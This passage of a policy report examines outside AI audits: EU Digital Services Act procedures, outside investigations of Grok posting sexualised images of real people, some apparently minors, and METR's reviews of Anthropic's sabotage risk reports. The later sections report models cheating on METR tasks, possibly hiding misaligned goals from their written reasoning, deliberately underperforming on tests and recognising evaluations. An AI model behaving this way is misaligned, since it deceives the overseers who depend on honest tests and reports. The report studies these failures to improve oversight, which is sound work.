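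Under the DSA, the company does its own harms discovery in a yearly risk assessment, and the auditor judges how well it did. The regulation requires the auditor to check where the company got its information, whether it considered the languages and regions in which people use the service, and whether it tested its assumptions with the groups most affected. The auditor also compares the situation before and after each measure the company took against a risk.

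The auditor must always test the company's internal controls, the processes by which it monitors its own compliance. But the auditor has to test an algorithm directly only if there are reasonable doubts about what the company has said, or if the auditor thinks it necessary. Much of an audit can therefore rest on documents, data analysis and interviews.

For every obligation, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions:

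- "Positive" means that the company complied.
- "Positive with comments" means that it complied, but the auditor has remarks on the company's benchmarks or suggests improvements that wouldn't change the conclusion.
- "Negative" means that it did not comply.

Each conclusion requires a "reasonable level of assurance", which the regulation defines as high but not absolute. If the evidence doesn't support that level, the auditor must explain why. The auditor then gives an overall opinion on the same three-part scale, and a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. A platform that failed one duty therefore gets the same overall opinion as one that failed twenty, so the conclusions on individual duties are far more informative than the overall opinion.

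### From a finding to the next year's audit

If the opinion is not positive, the auditor adds operational recommendations, each tied to a particular obligation, with a suggested timeframe. Within one month of receiving them, the company must adopt an audit implementation report that sets out what it will do. If it rejects a recommendation, it must give its reasons and describe any other steps it has taken to address the problem. It must publish the audit report and the implementation report within three months of receiving the audit.

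The next year's auditor checks whether the company met its duties in the previous round, including the implementation report, and examines every obligation again for the new period. If the same firm does both audits, it must explain how it kept its assessment objective.

To see how long this can take, suppose a search engine is designated on the same day as ChatGPT, and its first auditor finds that the company assessed the risks to elections without looking at any answers in Polish. The auditor gives a negative conclusion and recommends that the company include Polish within six months.

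| Approximate date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2026 | The Commission designates the service |
| January 2027 | The duties begin to apply and the first audited period starts |
| By January 2028 | The auditor completes the first report, with the finding on Polish |
| By February 2028 | The company adopts its implementation report |
| By April 2028 | The company publishes both reports |
| By early 2029 | The next auditor reports on the same obligation |

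In February 2028 the company may write that it has accepted the recommendation, but that is only a promise. A reader shouldn't consider the finding closed until the next auditor has examined the same obligation and reached a positive conclusion. Even then, an auditor who checked only that the new risk assessment has a chapter on Polish has confirmed only that the company did some paperwork. Somebody has to test the answers to find out whether the company now catches false ones about Polish elections.

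Europe's rules are much better on this point than New York's, which don't require anyone to respond to an audit. But a year could pass between a finding and an outside check, and the behaviour that led to the finding may be even older. That delay may be tolerable for a complaints form, but the developer of a chatbot could replace the underlying model several times in the same period, and the next auditor would be examining a rather different product.

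### Paid auditors, soft benchmarks and missing pages

The platform chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The company is also responsible for checking that the auditor meets the Act's conditions for independence. Those conditions offer some protection. The fee can't depend on the result, the auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the matters under audit in the previous 12 months, and the same firm can't audit the company for more than ten consecutive years. The auditor also has to choose the samples and write the report without interference from the company.

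These rules deal with bribes and obvious conflicts of interest, but not with an auditor's ordinary wish to keep a customer. *Null Compliance* cites research on air pollution that found systematic evidence of false data from regulated firms and from third-party auditors. That research shows that legally requiring firms to hire an outside auditor doesn't guarantee accurate data, though it doesn't show that auditors of online platforms falsify theirs. A regulator could remove most of the incentive to please the customer by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from a common fund.

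Benchmarks are a harder problem. The Act requires measures against risk to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", which doesn't specify a number. Under the Commission's regulation, the company gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor bases the audit criteria on them. If the auditor thinks a benchmark is too lenient, the regulation provides for a remark, which makes the result "positive with comments". A company could therefore pass by choosing an easy benchmark and meeting it.

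There is a reasonable case for this flexibility, because the same Act covers shops, social networks and search engines, and a fixed threshold that suited all of them would probably be useless. Auditors can also compare a company's risk assessment with those published by similar services, which puts some pressure on a company whose standards are unusually low. But these comparisons take time to build up, and ChatGPT's first auditor will have little to compare it with because it is the only AI assistant designated in its own right.

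Companies may also remove material from the public version of the reports if it is confidential or if publishing it could weaken the service's security, undermine public security or harm users. They must send the full version to the Commission and the national regulator, with their reasons for the removals. This works reasonably well when the regulator needs to act, but less well for a researcher who wants to know whether the evidence supports a conclusion. If the company has removed the sample size and the error rate, the researcher has to take a "positive" conclusion on trust.

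The Act also lets outside researchers request a platform's internal data to study the risks it poses and how well it has dealt with them. The national regulator must first vet these researchers, who have no contract with the platform to lose. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, is using this right to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026).

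### The first AI assistant on the list

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as platforms. ChatGPT is the first AI assistant to be designated, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The Commission described it as a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can search the web to answer users' prompts, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT has therefore not yet had an Article 37 audit, and the first report isn't due until about January 2028.

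A chatbot can also come under the Act as part of a larger service. In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*, a Commission source said the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is built into X. X is already designated, so its duties to assess and reduce risks can extend to a chatbot inside it.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the audit will cover. The designation is based on its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations never involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that OpenAI must assess risks from its service and from "related systems", and they think the chat function arguably counts as one. If the Commission agrees, an auditor could examine how OpenAI handles a teenager's conversation about self-harm. Otherwise, the auditor might be limited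 to answers that draw on the web, even though the same model also writes the answers that don't.

On the broad reading, an auditor could question OpenAI's staff and ask for internal test results on risks to minors, mental health, elections, fundamental rights and public security. The risks to public security might include helping someone plan an attack. OpenAI also has to assess the risks of any new function likely to have a critical impact before launching it, and the auditor later checks whether it did.

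But the duties apply only to services with a large public audience in the EU, so they don't cover a model that a developer uses only inside the company, however capable it is. ChatGPT's designation also doesn't cover the same model when OpenAI sells access to it and other businesses build it into their own products. A chatbot with 30 million EU users would fall below the threshold even if its model were more dangerous than ChatGPT's.

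The list of risks also has gaps. It was written for services that spread information, and it doesn't mention an AI agent that evades its developer's monitoring or breaks into another company's computers. An auditor might argue that public security covers some of this, but the developer could dispute it. Illinois SB 315 addresses audits of frontier developers more directly.

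## Outside investigations of sexualised images made by Grok

Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three yearly risk reports under the Act mentioned Grok, its built-in chatbot. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. The users, victims, reporters and researchers who exposed the problem had no inside access.

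Elon Musk's AI company xAI develops Grok, and its sister company X Corp. runs the social network X. SpaceX has owned both since February 2026. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) distinguishes three ways of using the chatbot. Users can mention the @Grok account under a post and get a public reply, chat with "Grok on X" inside the platform, or use a separate app or website. Other people can see images from the last two only if the user shares them, so outsiders could count only the images that the @Grok account posted.

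### How the harm came to light

Around April 2025, xAI let users tell the @Grok account to edit images. In July it introduced an image model that was better at preserving the face in the original photograph. On 23 and 24 December it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those that other people had posted. X Corp. and xAI told the Privacy Commissioner that they became aware of the sexual images on 28 December and began to investigate. The same day, the @Grok account posted an apology for an image of two girls estimated to be 12 to 16 years old.

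The volume rose sharply after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. The account posted more than 4.4 million images between that day and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) in *The New York Times*. Victims complained on X. One woman demanded that an image of her be deleted, saying she had never given permission for it.

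Copyleaks, which makes software for detecting AI-generated content, and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse images, were also documenting the images early on, according to Indicator, a publication about digital deception. By 2 January the French government had called the content "clearly illegal", according to Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026). Fatimah's *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (2026) reported that the Grok account then posted that there had been "lapses in safeguards" and that a fix was under way. The post was poor evidence of what xAI was doing, because a chatbot can write one whether or not engineers are working on a fix.

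Published test results had not revealed the problem. The model cards (summaries of a developer's own tests) that xAI released for Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 in 2025 mainly covered text responses, such as whether the model refused harmful written requests and how accurately it answered questions about weapons. Even a good test of the image model might have missed much of the problem because the harm also depended on the button, the public replies and the people using these features. A test of image quality would have counted the more accurate faces as an improvement, even though they made the fakes more convincing.

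*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the nonprofit AI Forensics, analysed 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok. Of these, 95.3% were replies, and in 97.5% of the replies the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. At least a quarter of all the mentions asked for an image. An auditor who spent an afternoon reading these threads would have learned that strangers could get Grok to alter someone's photograph in front of that person's followers.

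TechSpot noted that xAI had added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content in August 2025. In January 2026 a European Commission spokesman said it was "not the first time" that Grok had produced such output, according to Fortune (2026). AlgorithmWatch had been studying "nudify" tools, which remove the clothes from people in photographs, and asked X in June 2025 for data on accounts that promoted them. According to Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*, X refused, saying the research had not been shown to concern a systemic risk in the EU. X had given other researchers the same wording. AlgorithmWatch got data from Apple's and Google's app stores without much difficulty.

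AlgorithmWatch might not have found the Grok problem even with the data, since it was looking for other companies' tools. But it was trying to investigate the same kind of harm six months before the surge of Grok images, and X blocked its access to the data.

### Counting the images

By January people knew that the images existed, but not how common they were. Three groups estimated this by collecting images that Grok's account had posted and classifying them with AI models.

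| Count by | Dates of the images | Images examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | A person in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | A sexualised image of a woman | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | A sexualised image of a man, woman or child | 65% |

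Bouchaud collected images without filtering for content and used a Google model to classify each person's apparent age, gender and clothing. A manual check of 100 images agreed with the model's proportions, but a check that small could easily miss an error of several percentage points. Conger and colleagues used one model to find women and another to find sexual content, then reviewed a selection by hand. TechSpot reported that Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, found a still higher share, 85%.

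The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, took a random sample, which makes it the easiest of these counts to scale up. Its table, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, gives 12,995 sexualised images in the sample of 20,000. Grok had posted about 4.62 million images in those 11 days. The calculation is:

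estimated total = (sexualised images in sample ÷ sample size) × all images posted

= (12,995 ÷ 20,000) × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

Each image in the sample therefore stands for about 231 images on X. CCDH found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, and 101 × 231 gives its estimate of roughly 23,300.

A different random sample would have given a slightly different estimate. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion *p* in a sample of *n* images is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), which is about 0.7 percentage points here, or 31,000 images. Sampling error alone therefore gives a range of 2.97 to 3.03 million for the total. The estimate for children is much less certain because it is based on only 101 images, and the same method gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

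Mistakes by the classifier could matter more than sampling error. CCDH used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which had an F1 score of 95%, according to Red Hot Cyber, a cybersecurity news site. An F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged images that belong in the category, with recall, the share of images in the category that the model flags. If both were 95%, the errors would cancel out and 3 million would be about right. But precision of 91% with recall of 99.5% also gives an F1 score of 95%, and the true total would then be about 2.7 million. If those two figures were reversed, the total would be about 3.3 million. This uncertainty is roughly ten times as large as the sampling error, and a bigger sample would not reduce it.

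People also checked by hand every image the model had classified as showing a child. This check removes images of adults misclassified as children, but it doesn't find children the model missed.

Different definitions probably explain much of the gap between 41% and 65%. CCDH counted men and children as well as women, and it counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. It did not assess whether the people shown had agreed to the edit, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Some of the 3 million images may therefore show people who asked for a swimsuit picture of themselves.

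Figures for children are especially easy to misread. Bouchaud reported that about 400 images, 2% of the sample, showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, but most of these were not sexualised. A manual search of these 400 images found 30 young women or girls in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample. The comparable CCDH figure was 0.5%, for a slightly later period and under a wider definition.

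### From incident reports to audit questions

Other accounts soon dropped these qualifications. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a database of AI incidents with AI-written summaries. Its entry *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) describes all 3 million images as non-consensual, although CCDH had not measured consent. Vergnolle writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which presents the middle of an estimate as a minimum. This wording also treats CCDH's category as a legal one, although whether a particular image is illegal depends on the image and the country.

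An incident database is still useful for discovering harms if the auditor treats each entry as a lead to investigate. The January entry suggests testing whether a user can alter a stranger's photograph without consent. A second entry, OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026), suggests testing every way of accessing the model after a fix. The auditor has to get the numbers from the original study. Databases compiled from press reports also miss harms that happen in private and harms that nobody has noticed yet.

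### Evidence that disappears or is illegal to keep

A sample of public posts leaves out any that have already been deleted. Bouchaud collected the images on 2 January, when most of the content was still online, but X was already taking some of it down. Suppose 65% of a set of images are sexualised and the platform deletes half of those and nothing else. A researcher who collects the images after that will find that 48% are sexualised. The company deserves credit for the deletions, but the later figure is a poor measure of what the system had been producing.

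The system can also change without notice. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January. AI Forensics inferred that X had added some safeguards. An outsider can record the date of each image but usually can't tell whether a change came from the model, a filter, or different requests from users.

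Many countries make it a crime to possess sexual images of children, with at most narrow exceptions for research, so an auditor can't simply keep them on file for others to inspect. CCDH took precautions to avoid accessing abuse material. AI Forensics documented what it found, withheld the images, and reported suspected cases to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French organisation whose reports platforms must treat as a priority under the Digital Services Act. Withholding the images was responsible, but it means readers can't check the judgements behind the figures for children. A body with legal authority to handle such images could check those judgements on the public's behalf.

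Private use left even less evidence. AI Forensics, working with *Wired*, found that Grok's website and app could produce far more explicit images than the public account, including full nudity and sexual acts. Outsiders could not sample that output. When the Privacy Commissioner asked xAI how many harmful deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) the standalone service had made, the company said it had no reliable way to find out. X Corp. did have a figure for posts removed on the basis of reports from users in Canada, which was 126 by 6 March. That figure covers only successful complaints in one country, so it can't be compared with CCDH's worldwide estimate.

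### What the companies changed

X and xAI told the Privacy Commissioner that "adversarial users" had got round the safeguards with innocent-looking words, and that users bore primary responsibility for what they made. Bouchaud found that plain references to clothing were common in image requests, which suggests that many users had not needed to disguise what they wanted, though some surely did. The Commissioner rejected the argument about responsibility because the companies had built the tool and offered it as part of their business.

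On 8 January X limited image generation by the public account to paying users, and the number of images fell. People who did not pay could still edit images by other means, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). The following week, X said it would stop everyone from using the account to put real people in revealing clothing, and promised to block such images elsewhere on the service in places where they were illegal. Conger and colleagues found that the public account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis, though it still made images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits on the account did not apply to the app or the website.

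Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters then tested the chatbot themselves. They uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another, so everyone in the photographs was taking part in the test. They invented situations in which the person pictured had not consented. They did not ask for nudity or explicit sex acts, which might have broken the law, so the results don't show how the chatbot would have handled the most serious requests.

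Reuters found that Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) between 14 and 16 January, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. In 31 of the 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person pictured was vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the images would be used to degrade them. In a second round on 27 and 28 January, Grok produced such images for 29 of 43 prompts (67%).

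The fall of 14 percentage points could be a modest improvement, but the test is too small to establish one. The 95% margin of error on the fall is about 17 points, even if each prompt counts as an independent trial. The mix of prompts may also have differed between the rounds. Reuters asked what had changed between them, but the companies did not answer, and xAI repeatedly replied to the reporters with "Legacy Media Lies".

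The 24 failures to produce the requested image are also weaker evidence of a safeguard than they seem. Grok returned a message calling the request inappropriate in only seven cases. In others it gave no answer, returned a general error message, or made a picture of somebody else. An auditor who counted all 24 as refusals would credit the developer for some ordinary malfunctions.

Reuters also gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all three declined every time. This shows that a general-purpose chatbot could refuse these requests with the technology of January 2026, but not that these three would keep refusing a determined user.

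On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding Grok-made images of people who appeared to be minors. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that a new investigation had found explicit images on the platform. Hosting an image is a different failure from generating it, so this finding does not show whether the chatbot would still have made the same images in June.

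### Where the official cases stand

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada was the first to reach a conclusion, on 11 June 2026. He found that the companies had not obtained valid consent from the people shown and that their response had been insufficient. By then they had several layers of safeguards, but he found that they had not demonstrated that these worked, so he recorded the complaint as well-founded and unresolved. This approach puts the burden of proof on the developer, which knows what it changed and can run far more tests than nine reporters. His office recommended that X suspend Grok until it had comprehensive privacy safeguards, but the law doesn't let him force a company to comply, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users' valid consent* (2026). The companies disputed the findings but promised some of the measures he had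 asked for.

In Britain, the communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a case against X on 12 January and has used its legal powers to obtain information. In February it determined that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction in the case, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, describes a problem unrelated to the original reports, in which accounts that had not proved their age could see pornography in some conditions. X fixed this at once, and Ofcom set aside that part of the case without a finding. Ofcom is still examining whether X met its duties on illegal content. It has not issued a provisional decision, and X would have a right to reply to one before any fine, which could be up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

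The European Commission announced its own investigation on 26 January. It had not reached a decision by 3 December, when Vergnolle urged it to rule that platforms can't leave built-in services out of their risk reports. An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect that week. In a separate case, the EU had already fined X €120 million in late 2025, partly for denying researchers access to public data. In July 2026 the EU accepted X's proposed remedies for those breaches, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). The US government is joining Musk's attempt to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

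In November 2026 Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX under their consumer protection laws, according to *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes* (Chen, 2026). *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the states allege the company misled consumers about safety and deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users. A lawsuit might bring out internal messages that show what staff knew before 28 December, which we can't learn from the outside counts.

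### The legal risk of looking

CCDH published its estimate while X was still pursuing it in court over earlier research. X sued in 2023, claiming that CCDH broke the law when it collected data showing a rise in hate speech after Musk bought the company. A judge dismissed the suit in 2024, finding that it was about punishing CCDH for its speech, but an appeal was pending in January 2026. Even a researcher who wins such a case may spend years paying lawyers, and a smaller group might decide not to collect the data.

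Testing a chatbot directly carries other risks. According to TechSpot, X said in January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. That rule is sensible for abusers, but without an exception for research it also covers people testing whether a safeguard works. AI Forensics and CCDH avoided much of this risk by studying images that other people had already requested, and the reporters did so by using their own photographs and avoiding nudity.

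*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI developers make two commitments to researchers who act in good faith and follow set rules. Under a legal safe harbour, the developer promises not to sue them. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to suspend their accounts, or at least to give them a fair appeal. After seeing an early draft of the paper, OpenAI widened its legal protection to include some academic safety research. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. Both steps are voluntary, and neither binds xAI.

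A developer's promise also can't protect a researcher from criminal law. Only a legislature or a public authority can permit tests that might produce sexual images of children.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for researchers to report flaws, so that developers can reproduce them, and disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs. It also proposes a shared centre to pass each report to every developer whose system might have the same flaw. Computer security has had similar arrangements for decades.

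A common reporting channel would have been most useful for Grok before December. Someone who noticed a problem with image editing could have filed a report that xAI had to acknowledge, leaving a dated record of what the company had been told. The companies knew about the problem by 28 December, and millions of the images came later. It would have made little sense to wait quietly for a repair, as the Gender Shades auditors did for 52 days, when the method was already public and new victims were appearing every hour.

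## How Anthropic and OpenAI answered outside findings

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and OpenAI have given outside critics fuller answers than xAI, which replied "Legacy Media Lies" when Reuters asked about Grok's remaining failures. Anthropic's answers led its critics to withdraw several objections.

Since August 2025, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports at the company's invitation. The two sides did much of their arguing in private before METR published its reviews. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that OpenAI had not invited to review its work, accused OpenAI of releasing a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own rules required.

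### Reviewing an argument

Anthropic published its first risk report of this kind in October 2025 as practice. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk of sabotage by the company's deployed models at "very low, but not fully negligible". Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as deliberately doing poor work on safety research or poisoning the data used to train its successors.

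METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) mostly assesses Anthropic's argument, though METR also drew on its own earlier tests of Claude. The argument rested on the claims that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. For each claim, METR asked whether Anthropic had explained the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR itself believed the claim.

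METR also graded the severity of each objection. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue casts real doubt on a claim but does not overturn the main conclusion, and a critical issue probably would. METR grades the reasoning separately from whether it agrees with the conclusion, so it can accept a conclusion but reject the argument for it, as it did in 2026.

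Anthropic gave METR a full draft on 20 August 2025, along with the version it planned to publish, so METR could check what the company was leaving out. METR also received a draft of the internal review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and sample data from earlier tests. The reviewers could question staff in a shared Slack channel and talk to Apollo Research, another group that had tested an early version of the model.

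METR found the redactions reasonable. The only ones that mattered to its assessment concerned how much more computing went into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic said in its public report that METR had received this information.

### The assurance checklist

A reviewer who gets only the developer's argument may never learn of a fact that would undermine it. METR therefore writes down the assumptions its assessment depends on and asks the developer to confirm or deny each one, with a short explanation. It calls this an assurance checklist, and it was new when METR used one for OpenAI's GPT-5, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). The checklist for Anthropic included these assumptions:

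- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently lower its scores on the relevant dangerous abilities.
- Training had not directly penalised the model for writing down thoughts about deception, cheating or other misbehaviour.
- Nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on a test, at any point in its training.
- METR's access was good enough to get results close to the best that Anthropic had seen internally.
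- Anthropic had not withheld anything else that researchers would consider essential.

The second assumption matters because auditors read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training penalised the model for writing "I will cheat here", it may have learned to cheat without writing it down. Its transcripts would then show no sign of cheating, and an outsider could not tell from them whether the model was honest or had learned to hide its cheating.

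METR could not publish Anthropic's answers. It asked the company to let employees read them, since they might spot a false one. METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, and Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack. By publication, METR had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

One interview is very weak confirmation, and a developer determined to mislead METR could probably have done so. The checklist still makes deception harder, because the developer has to give a false written answer instead of just leaving something out. METR also asked whether any employee had reported a problem with the risk report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policy covered the report and that it had received no reports of the company breaking its safety policy on sabotage.

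### Objections that led to changes

In one of the checklist answers, Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's written reasoning. After METR asked for details, Anthropic looked into it further and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. It then revised parts of the risk report.

After the correction, METR still thought that Opus 4 might have learned to keep misaligned goals (ones its developer did not intend) out of its written reasoning, and the training pressure made this more plausible. METR graded this as a significant issue but considered it unlikely in practice because the model's abilities were limited. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version listed nine minor and three significant ones.

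METR published a review of each draft of the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, so readers can see what changed. Anthropic shared the first draft on 11 February 2026 and answered more than two dozen questions about it. METR sent back a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the revision let METR drop two significant and six minor issues, plus one that private correspondence had already settled.

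One of the two significant issues was where dangerous goals might come from. Anthropic's draft had focused on reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. METR objected that such goals could also arise earlier, while the model learns from huge amounts of text, or from the worked examples used to fine-tune it. In its review of the revised report, METR dropped the objection and moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on Anthropic's claim that such goals were unlikely.

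A smaller dispute concerned a score missing from Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had tested whether Opus 4.6 could misbehave so rarely that testers would miss it. It reported that it had not got the model's best performance and had little confidence in the results, but it left out the score. METR asked for the score, and Anthropic said privately that it was low. METR then marked the issue as resolved, although readers of the report still couldn't see why. Anthropic added information to the March version, and METR deleted the issue.

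### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not do a researcher's job was a survey of 16 employees. The company said none of them believed that better tools and software around the model could enable it to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

But according to Anthropic's own system card, the document of test results that accompanies a model, three of the 16 had first said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. In both reviews of the Opus 4.6 report, METR objected that the summary overstated the result and that the follow-up might have pressured people to change their answers.

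Anthropic used the survey again in a broader risk report dated February 2026, to argue that a model automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. While reviewing that argument, METR learned that one of the five employees had never directly given the negative answer. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different", according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

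METR disagreed that this made the answer a "no". It wrote that the accurate result was 15 people who put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one who had not directly answered. METR had made the same mistake in March by writing that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. It had relied on Anthropic's account and found the error only when it reviewed the survey again.

Anthropic was expected to correct the wording, so METR wrote an updated review without this objection. But METR advised readers to use the original review, which assessed the report as METR had received it. It also said it would publish another review if the final changes materially affected its opinion. This was the right way to handle a promised correction, because otherwise the objection could have been withdrawn while the error was still in the report.

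METR's more basic complaint was that the survey's most reassuring answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box, so even 16 such answers could not show that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option for below 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

The follow-up was also one-sided, because Anthropic questioned only the employees whose answers implied a higher risk. It could therefore only find mistakes that made the model look too capable, and would have missed any misreading of the question by the other 11. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it had received only summaries of those conversations.

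METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests had found no sign that Opus 4.6 could automate research in an important field, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that it had done so. METR wrote that without this outside evidence, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. A reviewer of an unreleased model would have no record of public use to rely on.

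### What Anthropic left unresolved

In March, METR still had two main objections to the Opus 4.6 report. One was that the survey and other evidence did not show where the model's abilities ended. The other concerned evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. METR expected Opus 4.6 to recognise many of Anthropic's invented scenarios as artificial, in which case its good behaviour there was little evidence of what it would do elsewhere. METR wanted Anthropic to measure how often the model recognised a test and how that affected its behaviour.

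METR had some evidence that Anthropic's tests were missing things. It had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's own tasks, compared with five for the previous model, though it had not checked the two models in exactly the same way. METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests.

Anthropic mostly resolved the objections it could answer by rewriting a passage or sharing a document. The largest remaining objections required new experiments, which are hard to do in the six days between METR's draft review and the revised report. But Anthropic could have resolved one remaining objection by adding a sentence. One condition of the conclusion in Anthropic's 2025 report was that no other major AI developer used Claude at scale with weaker safeguards. METR asked Anthropic to restore that condition and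 was still asking in March.

### The August 2026 report

By August 2026 Anthropic had expanded its argument about misalignment to eight numbered claims, two of which had four sub-claims each. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic asked for minor clarifications, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in a newsletter post, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

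METR had much better access for its review of the section on automated research, which it published on 5 November. Its staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

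Anthropic expressed more certainty in the public version of its report than in the private one. In the public version, it acknowledged that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. The company also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

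The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but left out the uncertainty. A reviewer who saw only the public version would have had nothing to compare it with and so could not have objected. METR's own estimate was about two, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3, so nobody could say with confidence whether the company was above or below two. More importantly, Anthropic could not rule out having passed two.

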